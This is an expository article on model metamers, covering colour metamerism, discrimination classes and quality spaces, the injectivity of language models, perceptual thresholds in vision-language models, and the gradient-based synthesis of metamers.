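# Model metamers and the discrimination classes of trained neural networks

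## Metamers, discrimination and quality spaces

A model metamer is an image or sound synthesized to make a trained neural network respond almost exactly as it does to some natural image or sound. The two may look or sound completely different to a person. The name comes from colour science, where metamers are lights of different composition that look the same. Philosophers are also interested in such cases, because some philosophers hold that the differences a perceiver can detect determine the qualities of its perceptual states, such as the redness involved in seeing a ripe tomato.

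Suppose a network trained to recognize objects is given a photograph of a bear. It processes the photograph in stages, which are layers or blocks of layers, and each stage produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers record the activations at a late stage, then adjust an image of random noise until it produces nearly the same activations there. The photograph is the reference stimulus, and the adjusted noise is its model metamer. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) did this with ten standard vision networks. The networks recognized the late-stage metamers as well as the photographs, but many of these metamers still looked like noise, and people choosing among 16 kinds of object did little better than chance. In *Deep neural networks don't see the world the way we do*,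 the McGovern Institute's account of the work for general readers, Jenelle Feather says the synthesized images lack any "interpretable features that a person could use".

### Why different lights can look the same

Colour vision is the oldest and best understood case of a perceiver responding identically to different things. Light reaching the eye has a spectrum, which is its power at each wavelength, and visible wavelengths run from roughly 400 to 700 nanometres (nm). The eye keeps very little of this information. Daytime colour vision depends on three types of light-sensitive cell in the retina, the L, M and S cones, which respond best to long, middle and short wavelengths. The vision scientist Andrew Stockman gives their peak sensitivities as 566, 541 and 441 nm.

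Brainard and Stockman explain in *Colorimetry* that wavelength affects the chance that a cone absorbs a photon, but an absorbed photon has the same effect whatever its wavelength. A single type of cone therefore cannot distinguish a change in wavelength from a change in intensity. In an example from the textbook chapter *Color Vision*, L cones are 40% as sensitive to light at 630 nm as to light at 570 nm, so 2.5 watts of the first excite them as much as 1 watt of the second, and an eye with only L cones could not tell the two lights apart.

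Normal colour vision escapes this by comparing three types of cone. For each type, multiply the light's power at every wavelength by the cone's sensitivity at that wavelength, and add up the products. If Φ(λ) is the power at wavelength λ, and l, m and s are the three sensitivities, the responses are:

L = Σ l(λ)Φ(λ), M = Σ m(λ)Φ(λ), S = Σ s(λ)Φ(λ)

All later colour processing of a small patch of light starts from these three numbers. A spectrum sampled at every nanometre from 380 to 780 has 401 values. Fixing the three responses gives three equations in 401 unknowns, which leaves 398 independent directions in which the spectrum can change without changing any response, as long as the power at every wavelength stays at or above zero. Infinitely many spectra therefore produce each ordinary colour.

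Real cone sensitivities make the point concrete. Stockman and Sharpe (2000) tabulated the sensitivity of each cone type per photon, as a fraction of its own peak. For yellow light at 590 nm the values are 0.893 for L cones and 0.453 for M cones. For green light at 545 nm they are 0.958 and 0.992, and for red light at 630 nm they are 0.361 and 0.053. S cones hardly respond to any of the three. It takes two equations to find how much green and red will together have the effect of 100 photons of yellow:

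| Light | Photons | L-cone response | M-cone response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow, 590 nm | 100 | 89.3 | 45.3 |
| Green, 545 nm | 37.7 | 36.1 | 37.4 |
| Red, 630 nm | 147.2 | 53.2 | 7.9 |
| Green and red together | 184.9 | 89.3 | 45.3 |

The mixture contains no light at 590 nm, yet an observer with these cones would see the same yellow. Vision scientists use a similar pair, with a deeper red, in a test called the Rayleigh match. The observer looks at a disc with yellow light in one half and a red and green mixture in the other, and adjusts the lights until the halves look identical. Colour screens, film and printing rely on the same fact. A reproduction need not contain the wavelengths of the original scene, because the eye has only three cone pigments to register them (*Foundations of Vision*, 1995).

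Metamers can be defined by appearance or by measurement. Brainard and Stockman define them by appearance, as physically different lights that match to an observer. The International Commission on Illumination (CIE), which sets standards for colour measurement, defines them in its entry on *metameric colour stimuli* as lights with different spectra and the same tristimulus values in a specified system of measurement. Tristimulus values are the amounts of three chosen primary lights that would match a given light. The two definitions approximately agree for colour, because colour measurement is based on matches that people made. They can disagree completely for a neural network, because an input can satisfy a numerical criterion of sameness for the network while looking different from the original to everyone who sees it.

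### The history of the word

*Foveated metamers of the early visual system* (Broderick, Rufo and colleagues, 2026) traces metamers to Isaac Newton, who noted that a mixture of wavelengths can produce the colour of a single one. The perceptual use of the word "metamer" goes back to a 1919 chapter by the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald. Colour matches had already led Thomas Young and Hermann von Helmholtz to the theory that colour vision has three dimensions, more than a century before physiologists could measure the three types of cone directly. Researchers later applied the idea to texture and to peripheral vision, where the visual system keeps something like local averages of image features, taken over windows that widen with distance from the point of gaze. Two images with the same averages in every window should then look the same to a person whose gaze stays fixed. Broderick and colleagues tested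 this by synthesizing images to match 20 photographs. When the images matched only in average brightness, the windows had to be small for people to stop noticing a difference from the photograph. When they also matched in contrast energy, a measure of how much pattern there is at each scale and orientation, the windows could be about four times as wide.

In all this work, researchers used metamers to study people. Feather and colleagues applied the method to trained networks, matching a network's own activations and using people as outside judges. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) later applied it to networks that process graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. In *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) applied it to models that predict activity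 in the human visual cortex from the features of 80 pretrained networks, grouped by design into 15 families. They synthesized images to match photographs for one family, then tested them on the others. On a scale where 1 is the typical difference in predicted response between two unrelated pictures, the average mismatch was 0.09 within the family and 0.41 outside it. Different kinds of model therefore often differ in which images they treat as the same, even when fitted to the same brain data.

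*The Demands of Geometry on Color Vision* notes that colour metamers of the kind made in the laboratory are rare in natural images. Late-stage model metamers are also unlikely to appear by chance in photographs. This rarity does little to weaken either as evidence, because the three dimensions of colour vision were first revealed by matches that observers made between artificial lights.

### Invariance and its two failures

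A system is invariant to a change in its input if its response stays the same. Recognition requires invariance. A chair produces very different patterns of light when seen from the front and from above, and a viewer who treated every pattern as a new object would never learn what a chair is. Similarly, a listener has to recognize the same word from different speakers and in different tones of voice. The usual hypothesis is that sensory systems build up such invariances over successive stages, and that networks acquire them through training, which adjusts a network's internal parameters until it performs its task well.

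Later stages of a strictly feedforward network cannot recover information that an earlier stage discards, so two inputs that produce identical activations at one stage also produce identical activations at every later stage. The set of metamers for a given photograph therefore stays the same or grows from one stage to the next. Broderick and colleagues assume the same nesting in human vision. Two lights that produce the same cone responses remain indistinguishable at every later stage of processing, and two images that produce different cone responses may still become indistinguishable at a later stage.

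A network that learns to label photographs has to ignore some differences, such as the angle of a chair, but the task doesn't require it to ignore only the differences that people ignore. It may become too invariant, at least by human standards, and fail to respond to large changes that never affected the correct label in its training photographs. A noise-like metamer differs from its reference stimulus by changes of this kind.

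A network can also have the opposite fault, too little invariance. An adversarial example is an input altered so slightly that people judge it as before, but the network's decision changes. For example, a network may label a photograph of a bear as an unrelated object after someone adds a pattern too faint for people to see. The common countermeasure is adversarial training, in which developers generate such examples during training and present them to the network with their original, correct labels. This is meant to make the network insensitive to differences that people miss. Before running their experiment, Feather and colleagues did not think it was obvious whether adversarial training would also make the network sensitive to differences that people see.

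People also have large invariances. Human metamers are physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart, and coloured lights are the most familiar kind. At the resolution and size that Broderick and colleagues used, one sample of white noise looks like another, although the two may differ at nearly every pixel. So the existence of model metamers is not a defect in itself, but we still need to explain which inputs are metamers for a network and which are metamers for people.

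### From discrimination to quality

An input's discrimination class is the set of inputs that a system cannot tell apart from it. This definition requires a criterion for telling inputs apart. For colour, one criterion is whether two lights produce the same three cone responses, and by that criterion the yellow light and the red and green mixture in the table belong to one class. Colour matching is symmetric and, as Brainard and Stockman explain, transitive, meaning that if one light matches a second and the second matches a third, the first matches the third.

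Another criterion uses the just noticeable difference (JND), the smallest difference between two stimuli that a subject detects at a set rate, for example on three trials out of four. This criterion may not divide stimuli into separate classes, because each step in a row of colour samples can be too small to notice while the first and last samples look plainly different. JNDs also vary across colour space. The classic measurements are the MacAdam ellipses, which mark how far a colour can shift before an observer begins to notice a mismatch. *Color constancy in real-world settings* gives their sizes as 0.23 to 0.89, nearly a fourfold range, on a colour-difference scale intended to make equal numbers represent equally visible steps.

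Data on which stimuli look the same do not determine the perceptual distances between those that look different. Broderick and colleagues stress that the three-number account of colour predicts which lights will look identical, but not how easily people will tell the others apart. Orange, red and blue lights produce different cone responses, so matching data put them in separate classes but do not show that orange is closer to red than to blue.

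A quality space supplies that further structure. Clark (2000), in *A Theory of Sentience*, defines it as an ordering of the qualities that a sense presents, in which relative distance represents relative similarity. In the space for colour, orange lies between red and yellow and far from blue. Clark also distinguishes two things that the word "red" can describe, which are how an apple looks and the property of the viewer's perceptual state that makes it look that way. The state is not literally red, and Clark follows the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars in writing its property as red*. Red* is a mental quality, meaning a property of a perceptual state that enables its subject to discriminate stimuli. Mental qualities resemble one another in the same pattern as the colours do, so a quality space can order them too. In an influential version of the theory by the philosopher David Rosenthal, a subject's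 capacity to discriminate is enough to determine the whole ordering.

If that is right for people, do a trained network's discrimination classes also define a quality space for it? A network, too, responds alike to some inputs and differently to others, and researchers can examine its responses far more closely than a brain's. Colour suggests some caution, since classes by themselves determine which stimuli share a position but not the distances between positions. Researchers would also have to choose which stage of the network defines the classes. Two images that produce matching responses at the last stage may produce very different ones at the first, whereas the theory concerns what a whole subject can tell apart.

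Suppose a photograph of a bear and a patch of static belong to one discrimination class for a network, though humans easily tell them apart. One could conclude that the two images share a position in the network's quality space, which is therefore very unlike the human one. One could also conclude that sameness of late-stage activations was the wrong criterion for discrimination, or that the network discriminates inputs without having mental qualities at all. Which conclusion is right depends partly on how the theory derives qualities from discrimination, and partly on what it means for a network to be unable to tell two inputs apart.

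## When a network cannot tell two inputs apart

Whether a network can tell two inputs apart depends on where in the network one looks and on how close two responses have to be to count as the same. The strictest criterion is identity. Write fₗ(x) for the activations that a network computes at stage l for an input x. The discrimination class of x at that stage is

Cₗ(x) = {x′ : fₗ(x′) = fₗ(x)}

which is the set of all inputs x′ whose activations at stage l agree with those of x in every number. Equality is transitive, so these classes never overlap, and every possible input belongs to exactly one of them.

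### How classes grow from stage to stage

Suppose an input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a stage has two units. One computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and the other ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

| Input | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 4 | 2 | (4, 2) |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 0 | (4, 0) |
| (0, 4) | 4 | −4 | (4, 0) |

ReLU turns the −4 into 0, so (2, 2) and (0, 4) both give (4, 0). Every other input whose two numbers add up to 4, with x₁ no larger than x₂, also gives (4, 0), so the class is infinite. The input (3, 1) is alone in its class, since no other pair of numbers has a sum of 4 and a difference of 2. The same stage can therefore preserve some inputs exactly while merging infinitely many others.

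If the next stage has a single unit that passes on only the sum, all three inputs give 4 there, so that stage does not distinguish (3, 1) from the other two. No later stage can separate them, because each stage of a feedforward network receives only the activations of the stage before it. In symbols, fₗ₊₁(x) = g(fₗ(x)) for some fixed function g, so Cₗ(x) is always contained in Cₗ₊₁(x).

Many networks also have skip connections, which carry activations around one or more layers and add them back in afterwards. Suppose a skip connection adds the original input to the activations in the table. Then (2, 2) gives (6, 2) and (0, 4) gives (4, 4), so two inputs that had the same activations are distinct again. The two units held only some of the information passed to later layers, and the skip connection carried the rest. For this reason, Feather and colleagues made metamers only at stages where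 all branches meet, which ensured that the later stages and the final decision matched too.

### How many images share a class

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. ResNet50, a standard network for recognizing objects, reduces it to 2,048 features just before classifying it. Small changes to the image can move those features in at most 2,048 independent directions, so the image can change in at least 150,528 − 2,048 = 148,480 dimensions while the features stay fixed. This count applies at a regular point, meaning an image around which the network is smooth and the number of independent directions in which the features can move is constant. The same reasoning applies to colour, where three cone responses left 398 free dimensions in a spectrum of 401 values.

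The count treats pixel values as continuous, but stored images usually limit each one to 256 levels. That still leaves 2 to the power 1,204,224 possible images, while 2,048 features of 32 bits each can form at most 2 to the power 65,536 patterns. Enormous numbers of images must therefore produce exactly the same features on any real computer.

Even a class with 148,480 dimensions could in principle consist entirely of pictures that people would recognize as the same bear, so finding out what it contains takes experiments.

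### Why language models almost never merge two prompts

For text, the identity criterion gives nearly the opposite result. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that Transformers, the usual kind of language model, are generically injective, which means that different prompts almost always produce different activations. A Transformer processes a prompt as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and computes a list of activations at each one. The theorem concerns the activations at the last token, which the model uses to predict the next token. It assumes prompts of limited length, random starting parameters and a finite number of ordinary training steps. It also assumes that the network's component functions are real-analytic, a strong smoothness condition that ReLU does not meet but GELU, a common alternative, does.

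The proof starts with two different prompts, s and s′, and the squared distance between their activations r as a function of the model's parameters θ:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, like a curve on a plane. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one setting of the parameters that separates the two prompts, so the function measuring their difference is not zero everywhere. Random starting parameters therefore have probability zero of merging the prompts. Each training step can only stretch or bend the range of likely parameter values, so it cannot squash a region with volume onto the thin set where the prompts merge. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the conclusion holds for all pairs at once.

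The two-unit network gives some intuition for this, although it uses ReLU. If one weight changes slightly, so that the first unit computes ReLU(1.01x₁ + x₂), the input (2, 2) gives (4.02, 0) while (0, 4) still gives (4, 0). The network can now tell these two inputs apart, but it gives (2, 2) the same output as (0, 4.02) and infinitely many other inputs. Two inputs chosen in advance almost never produce exactly the same output, even in a network with very large classes. Prompts resemble inputs chosen in advance, because they are isolated points in the space of numbers that a language model can process. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) similarly treats language models as invertible for the restricted inputs they actually receive, while a search over arbitrary inputs can approximate a model's output without ending up anywhere near the original input.

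Experimental results are consistent with the theorem. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in six language models and found no two the same. They also wrote an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from one layer's activations at every token. On the small model GPT-2, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without an error, in about 28 seconds each.

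The theorem applies to exact real numbers, but computers round. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in the experiments, has 4,096 activations at each token and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. At 16 bits per activation, there are more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible activation patterns at a token. Some of these prompts must therefore produce the same pattern, though nobody is likely to find such a pair by chance.

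For language models, then, the identity criterion still applies, but it puts practically every prompt in a class of its own. A sentence with a stray comma is as distinct from the original as a sentence on another subject, so the classes do not show which texts a model treats alike. Any useful grouping has to come from distances between activations or from the model's behaviour. The criterion still yields large classes for images, at least when a network compresses images as ResNet50 does. Nikolaou and colleagues leave vision Transformers as an open problem.

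### Thresholds and decisions

In practice, researchers cannot find exact matches even where they exist. Feather and colleagues used two looser criteria. They accepted a metamer if its activations matched those of the reference stimulus far better than the activations of two randomly chosen natural examples matched each other, and if the network gave the metamer and the reference the same label. Researchers can also test whether the system can report a difference between two inputs.

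| Criterion | Two inputs count as the same if | Transitive? | What researchers must choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | All activations agree | Yes | The stage |
| Threshold | Their activations differ by no more than a set amount | No | The stage, the measure of distance and the threshold |
| Decision | The network gives both the same label | Yes | The task and its labels |
| Same/different test | A readout or the model itself cannot reliably report a difference | Not in general | The readout or question, and the required success rate |

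A single activation shows why thresholds behave differently. Suppose three inputs produce activations of 0, 0.6 and 1.2, and two inputs match if their activations differ by at most 1. The input at 0.6 matches both of the others, but those two do not match each other. The same difficulty arose for JNDs with the row of colour samples, and the philosopher Nelson Goodman worked on it for human colour matching.

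A threshold also breaks the nesting of classes. If the next stage doubles every activation, the inputs at 0 and 0.6 move to 0 and 1.2, so a pair that matched at one stage no longer matches at the next. This happens in real networks. Among the 100,000 prompts that Nikolaou and colleagues collected, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and every pair was at least 0.62 apart in the last layer. With a threshold of 0.1, at least one pair would match at the first layer and none at the last.

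The choice of threshold can determine what a study can find. In *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?*, Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026) compared human colour discrimination with that of 50 vision encoders, networks that turn images into activations. Around each reference colour, they sampled 250 colours that people cannot distinguish from it and 250 that people can. They then took the 250 colours with the most similar activations as the encoder's region of indistinguishable colours. The best encoder's region overlapped the human one by about 0.22, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. This result is hard to interpret because picking 250 of the 500 colours at random would give an overlap of about 0.33. The method also makes every encoder's region as large as the human one, so it can compare the regions' shapes but cannot show whether an encoder is more or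 less sensitive to colour than people are.

Grouping inputs by the network's decision avoids an arbitrary distance threshold, but the classes are very coarse. All photographs that a network labels "bear" fall into one class, even if their activations are very different. *Just Noticeable Difference Modeling for Deep Visual Features* (2026) defines a "feature JND" as the largest distortion of a network's activations that leaves its performance on a task intact. This definition justifies the threshold, but only relative to that task. A distortion that doesn't affect how well a network names animals might greatly affect how well it judges how far away the animals are.

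### Why a network without noise has no natural threshold

People have just noticeable differences (JNDs) partly because their responses to the same stimulus vary from one occasion to the next. Suppose that random noise with a standard deviation of 1 affects each of the earlier activations of 0, 0.6 and 1.2. An observer judging which of two inputs has the higher activation will be right about 66% of the time when the activations differ by 0.6, and about 80% of the time when they differ by 1.2. If the JND is the difference that the observer judges correctly three times out of four, it is about 0.95. The threshold near 1 now follows from the noise, so it doesn't have to be set by hand.

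Most trained networks have no such noise when they process an input. The same image gives the same activations every time, apart from minor effects of computer arithmetic. A simple readout can separate any two different lists of activations, a and b. It multiplies each activation by the corresponding entry of a − b, adds up the products, and checks whether the total is above or below the midpoint of the totals for a and b. With no noise, this readout is right on every trial, however small the difference. The JND is therefore zero, and the threshold criterion again requires the activations to be identical.

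A measurable threshold therefore needs a source of error or a limit on the readout. One option is to train a single readout on many pairs and test it on new ones. In *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026), a network learned to compare the strength of correlation in two charts. The study simulated 100 participants by generating new charts for each, and defined the JND as the difference that the network judged correctly 75% of the time. The network's JNDs were close to the human average. The variability came from the charts, and the threshold reflects both what the network's activations contain and how well it had learned the task.

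Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, object to trained readouts for this reason. They also object to measuring distances between activations, because nothing guarantees that the network uses the chosen distance. They prefer to prompt the model and use its answers.

### Asking vision-language models

A vision-language model combines a vision encoder with a language model so that it can answer questions about images, which lets researchers give it the same kinds of test that they give people. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues showed such models patches of filtered noise at 160 levels of contrast and asked whether a pattern was present. The threshold was the contrast at which a model answered yes half the time. They compared eight open models with a standard curve of human sensitivity across coarse and fine patterns.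 Correlations ranged from 0.31 to 0.86, and no model matched both the shape and the height of the human curve. Some models also often changed their answer about the same contrast when the question was worded differently, across 25 versions.

Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models*, measured thresholds for differences between two images. They distorted photographs in steps and asked 20 models whether there was any noticeable difference from the original. These are some of their average thresholds, on scales that run to 50 steps, or 100 for JPEG compression:

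| Distortion | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 1.24 | 1.25 | 1.27 | 2.87 |
| Noise | 2.24 | 7.76 | 8.69 | 12.83 |
| Colour saturation | 4.18 | 9.69 | 8.93 | 25.46 |
| Contrast | 3.42 | 14.96 | 15.57 | 29.42 |
| Text watermark | 1.73 | 25.15 | 20.37 | 29.63 |
| JPEG compression | 52.68 | 41.28 | 44.38 | 97.19 |

The best models detected blur at about the same level as people did, and JPEG compression at a lower level. They needed much larger changes than people did to detect a faint watermark. The comparison probably favours people, because the 12 human participants looked for flicker between the images, which makes small differences easier to spot. Chen and colleagues also found that naming the type of distortion in the question lowered the models' thresholds for blur by 38% on average. For several smaller models, more than 80% of responses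 were invalid, which raised their thresholds regardless of how well they could detect the distortions.

A yes-or-no question also mixes discrimination with response bias. In a pilot test, the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B reported a contrast difference in 75% of pairs that were too similar for people to distinguish. Yet in the main test its contrast threshold was 36 steps out of 50, much worse than GPT-4o's. A tendency to say yes could explain the pilot result. The procedure could not measure how often a model reports a difference between identical images, because it compared only images that differed.

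Signal detection theory offers a remedy. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) applies it to a test in which models judge whether two photographs show the same individual animal. If H is the rate of saying "same" when the animals are the same, and F is the rate of saying "same" when they differ, then discriminability is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations. Suppose a model says "same" for 90% of matching pairs and for 60% of the others. Its d′ is 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03, which is only moderate discrimination, despite the impressive 90%. A model that always says "same" has a d′ of zero. Another way to reduce the bias is to make the model choose between two stimuli, as *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) does with pairs of noise patches that differ in contrast.

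The models that Chen and colleagues tested date from 2024 and early 2025. Wan, Zheng and Chang (2026), in *VDiff-Bench*, gave 11 mostly newer models 1,756 questions about what had changed between two images. Each question had four possible answers, including "no difference", which was always wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 89.6% correct. It and four other models got every question about added noise right, but Grok 4.3 got only 5.3% of those right, despite scoring 96.4% on changes of motion or pose. Wan and colleagues used only one strength of noise, about twice the level that GPT-4o first noticed in Chen and colleagues' study, judging by that study's image-error figures. A perfect score therefore does not show that thresholds have fallen since. Recent models still do poorly on harder material. In *DiffSpot* (2026), the best of 13 models found 40.7% of the small changes made to web pages.

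When a vision-language model fails to report a difference, its vision encoder may still have registered it. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, found that on tasks such as judging depth, models did much worse than a direct readout of their encoders and sometimes fell to near chance. The visual information remained accessible throughout the model, and retraining the language part helped most, according to the *Hidden in plain sight* project page. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for counting. When test pictures showed an unfamiliar number of things, models often gave the familiar number. A readout from an intermediate layer favoured the correct count in about half of these errors for a smaller Qwen model and in 62.5% for a larger one.

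Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, looked for the same gap by blurring the part of an image that a question was about. The study focused on 83 cases in which the blur had almost no effect on one model's output. Simple readouts trained on the encoders of six models told blurred from clean images with 72–79% accuracy, but the models' preferred answers changed in only 2–11% of cases. The difference between these figures is smaller than it looks, because guessing would give the readouts 50% accuracy and the correct answer to a question may well stay the same after some blur. Still, the encoders clearly preserved a difference between the images that seldom changed the models' answers.

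The answer format can also hide a discrimination. Frontera Del Valle (2026), in *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models*, tested colour judgements with different ways of naming the options. Two models that tied when the options were English colour names differed by 39 points under one system of colour coordinates and by 54 points, in the opposite direction, under another. So two images that are distinct at the encoder can be distinct or indistinguishable in the model's answers, depending on the wording of the question. A quality space built from the encoder could differ greatly from one built from the answers, and it is partly a philosophical question which of the two captures the network's own discrimination.

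## How model metamers are synthesized

Researchers make a model metamer using gradient descent, the method also used to train networks. Training adjusts the network's weights, its internal parameters, but here the weights stay fixed and each step changes the image. Feather, Durango and colleagues used an earlier version of the procedure on images and speech in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (2019), and Feather and colleagues refined it for their 2023 study.

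### The search, step by step

Let A be the activations that the reference stimulus produces at the chosen stage, and A′ those that the current image produces there. The search tries to minimize the relative error

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a list of numbers, meaning the square root of the sum of their squares. An error of 0 is a perfect match. The procedure is:

1. Run the reference stimulus through the network and record A.
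2. Fill an image with random noise.
3. Run this image through the network and compute A′ and the error.
4. Work backwards through the network to find the gradient, which gives, for every pixel value, how fast the error would rise if that value increased.
5. Change all the pixel values a little in the direction that lowers the error, and return to step 3.

Feather and colleagues took 24,000 steps for each metamer. They drew the starting pixel values from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, so the starting image looks like faintly speckled grey. They started from noise to avoid favouring any kind of object.

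They also capped the length of each step, measured over all the pixel changes together. The cap began at 1 and halved after every 3,000 steps, ending at 1/128. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a step of length 1 changes a typical pixel value by about 0.0026, which is less than the gap between two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. But the steps could add up to a distance of nearly 6,000, and an all-black image is only 388 away from an all-white one. The cap therefore left the search enough total distance to reach any image, and shrinking the cap let the search converge.

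The small network from the previous section has two units, which compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), so the input (2, 2) gives the activations (4, 0). Suppose that (2, 2) is the reference stimulus and the search starts at (0, 1), which gives (1, 0). The first activation is equally sensitive to x₁ and x₂, and the second stays at 0, so each step raises x₁ and x₂ by the same amount. The search ends at (1.5, 2.5), which also gives (4, 0) and is therefore a metamer of (2, 2). If the search starts at (−1, 2) instead, it ends at (0.5, 3.5), another metamer of (2, 2).

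In both cases the search leaves the difference between the two inputs unchanged, because the stage does not respond to it there. The search removes only the noise that affects the activations. This may partly explain why metamers from late stages look like noise, although in a real network the changes the search makes can look like noise too.

### Why the search needs an altered ReLU

The search can get stuck when the chosen stage ends in a ReLU. If the ReLU's input is negative, a slight change to it leaves the output at zero. The gradient is then zero, so the search has no direction to follow. Feather and colleagues found such stages hard to match because the starting noise left many activations at zero.

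Suppose the reference stimulus is now (3, 1), which gives activations of (4, 2), and the search again starts at (0, 1). The second unit receives −1 and outputs 0. Its target is 2, but its gradient is zero, so only the first unit guides the search. Both inputs rise by 1.5 to (1.5, 2.5), where the activations are (4, 0), and the search stops with a relative error of 0.45.

The remedy is to set the ReLU's derivative to 1 for negative inputs too when computing the gradient. At (1.5, 2.5), the second unit's shortfall of 2 then pushes x₁ up and x₂ down until the search reaches (3, 1), the only input with the right activations. Feather and colleagues made this change only at the stage they were matching, and only when computing gradients, so the network's responses stayed the same.

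In the published reviews of the earlier paper, which was accepted at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2019), one reviewer asked why the search did not simply match the values going into the ReLU. That would be stricter than matching the values after it. The inputs (2, 2) and (0, 4) give (4, 0) and (4, −4) before the ReLU, but both give (4, 0) after it. Matching the values before the ReLU would therefore rule out (0, 4) as a metamer of (2, 2), even though every later stage of this network responds to them identically.

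### Deciding whether a match is good enough

The search runs for a finite number of steps, so it stops short of an exact match. The error also does not fall steadily towards a single lowest point, so a search that only moves downhill can settle where the error is above zero, as it did at (1.5, 2.5). Feather and colleagues therefore kept only metamers that matched far better than chance and received the same label as the original.

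For the first test, they compared A with A′ on three measures. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two lists follow a straight-line relationship, and Spearman correlation does the same for the rank order of their entries. The third is the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels:

SNR = 10 log₁₀( ‖A‖² / ‖A − A′‖² )

This ratio expresses the relative error in decibels, so an error of 0.1 gives 20 decibels and an error of 0.01 gives 40. It detects mismatches that the correlations miss. If every activation were twice as large as it should be, both correlations would be perfect, but the ratio would be 0 decibels.

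They also computed each measure for 1,000,000 random pairs of images or sounds from the training data. A metamer had to fall outside the full range of these values on all three measures. A fixed cutoff would be less informative, because unrelated photographs may produce similar activations at some stages. For example, if their correlations often reached 0.9 at one stage, a correlation of 0.9 there would not be evidence of a match.

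For the label test, the network classified images into 16 object categories and speech into 794 categories. For networks without labels, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the activations. Very few metamers passed the first test but failed the label test. The label test is still useful because small differences at one stage can grow at later ones.

These tests show that a match is much closer than chance, but an inexact match can still pass them. Another NeurIPS reviewer objected that some activations in the 2019 study had a correlation of only about 0.9 with their targets, even though the original image is an exact solution. The reviewer also suspected that deeper layers were harder to match. If so, people might fail to recognize late-stage metamers because the search had failed, regardless of the network's invariances.

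Later evidence is mostly against this. In the 2023 study, correlations were generally close to 1, and the remaining differences in match quality did not predict which metamers people could recognize. In an older study of a similar search, the network's last layer was the easiest to match.

### Which metamers the search finds

The search returns only one member of a discrimination class for each starting point, and Feather and colleagues acknowledge that it may not sample the class evenly. This matters little for their main question, since a single unrecognizable metamer is enough to show that a network ignores a difference people notice. It is a bigger problem for comparisons between networks, because the search might happen to find stranger metamers for one than for another.

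Uneven sampling can also hide invariances. Broderick, Herrera-Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Biasing optimization to find more informative model metamers*, used a simple model of an early stage of vision that responds mainly to medium-sized detail. They made pairs of metamers for a picture of Albert Einstein, starting from different patches of noise. With the standard search, the two images in a pair looked the same to people. They then added a term that rewarded differences between the two images. One pair showed a darker and a brighter face, and in another pair one image had a bold diagonal grating across it. The model responded to all of these images as it did to the original, so the standard search had made the model's invariances look narrower than they were.

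### Feature inversion and natural-image priors

The search developed from feature inversion, the attempt to reconstruct an image from a network's activations. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, started from noise and used gradient descent to minimize the square of nearly the same error. They trace similar algorithms back to a 1986 paper by R. J. Williams. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, instead trained a second network to turn activations back into images. This second network could recover colours and rough outlines even from the probabilities that the first network gave to each label. But it returns only one image for each set of activations, so it does not reveal the other images that would produce them.

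Mahendran and Vedaldi wanted to see what information each layer kept, so they added two natural-image priors, which are penalties that steer the search towards images resembling photographs. One keeps pixel values within a normal range. The other penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels:

R(x) = Σ [ (xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − xᵢ,ⱼ)² + (xᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − xᵢ,ⱼ)² ]

where xᵢ,ⱼ is the pixel in row i and column j. A row of four pixels with the values 0.4, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6 has a penalty of 0.12, but an even rise from 0.4 to 0.6 has a penalty of only 0.013. The search then minimizes the error plus each penalty multiplied by a coefficient, which determines how much the penalty counts.

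The lowest point of a sum is rarely the lowest point of each part, so a smoother image usually comes with a worse match. Mahendran and Vedaldi measured this on a close copy of AlexNet, an early network for recognizing objects. These are some of their average errors, as percentages of the typical distance between the activations of two photographs:

| Layer | Weak smoothing | 10 times stronger | 100 times stronger |
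|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 10.0 | 20.2 | 40.8 |
| Third convolution | 14.5 | 14.4 | 25.6 |
| Fifth convolution | 12.6 | 15.4 | 25.7 |
| Final layer | 5.3 | 5.9 | 8.5 |

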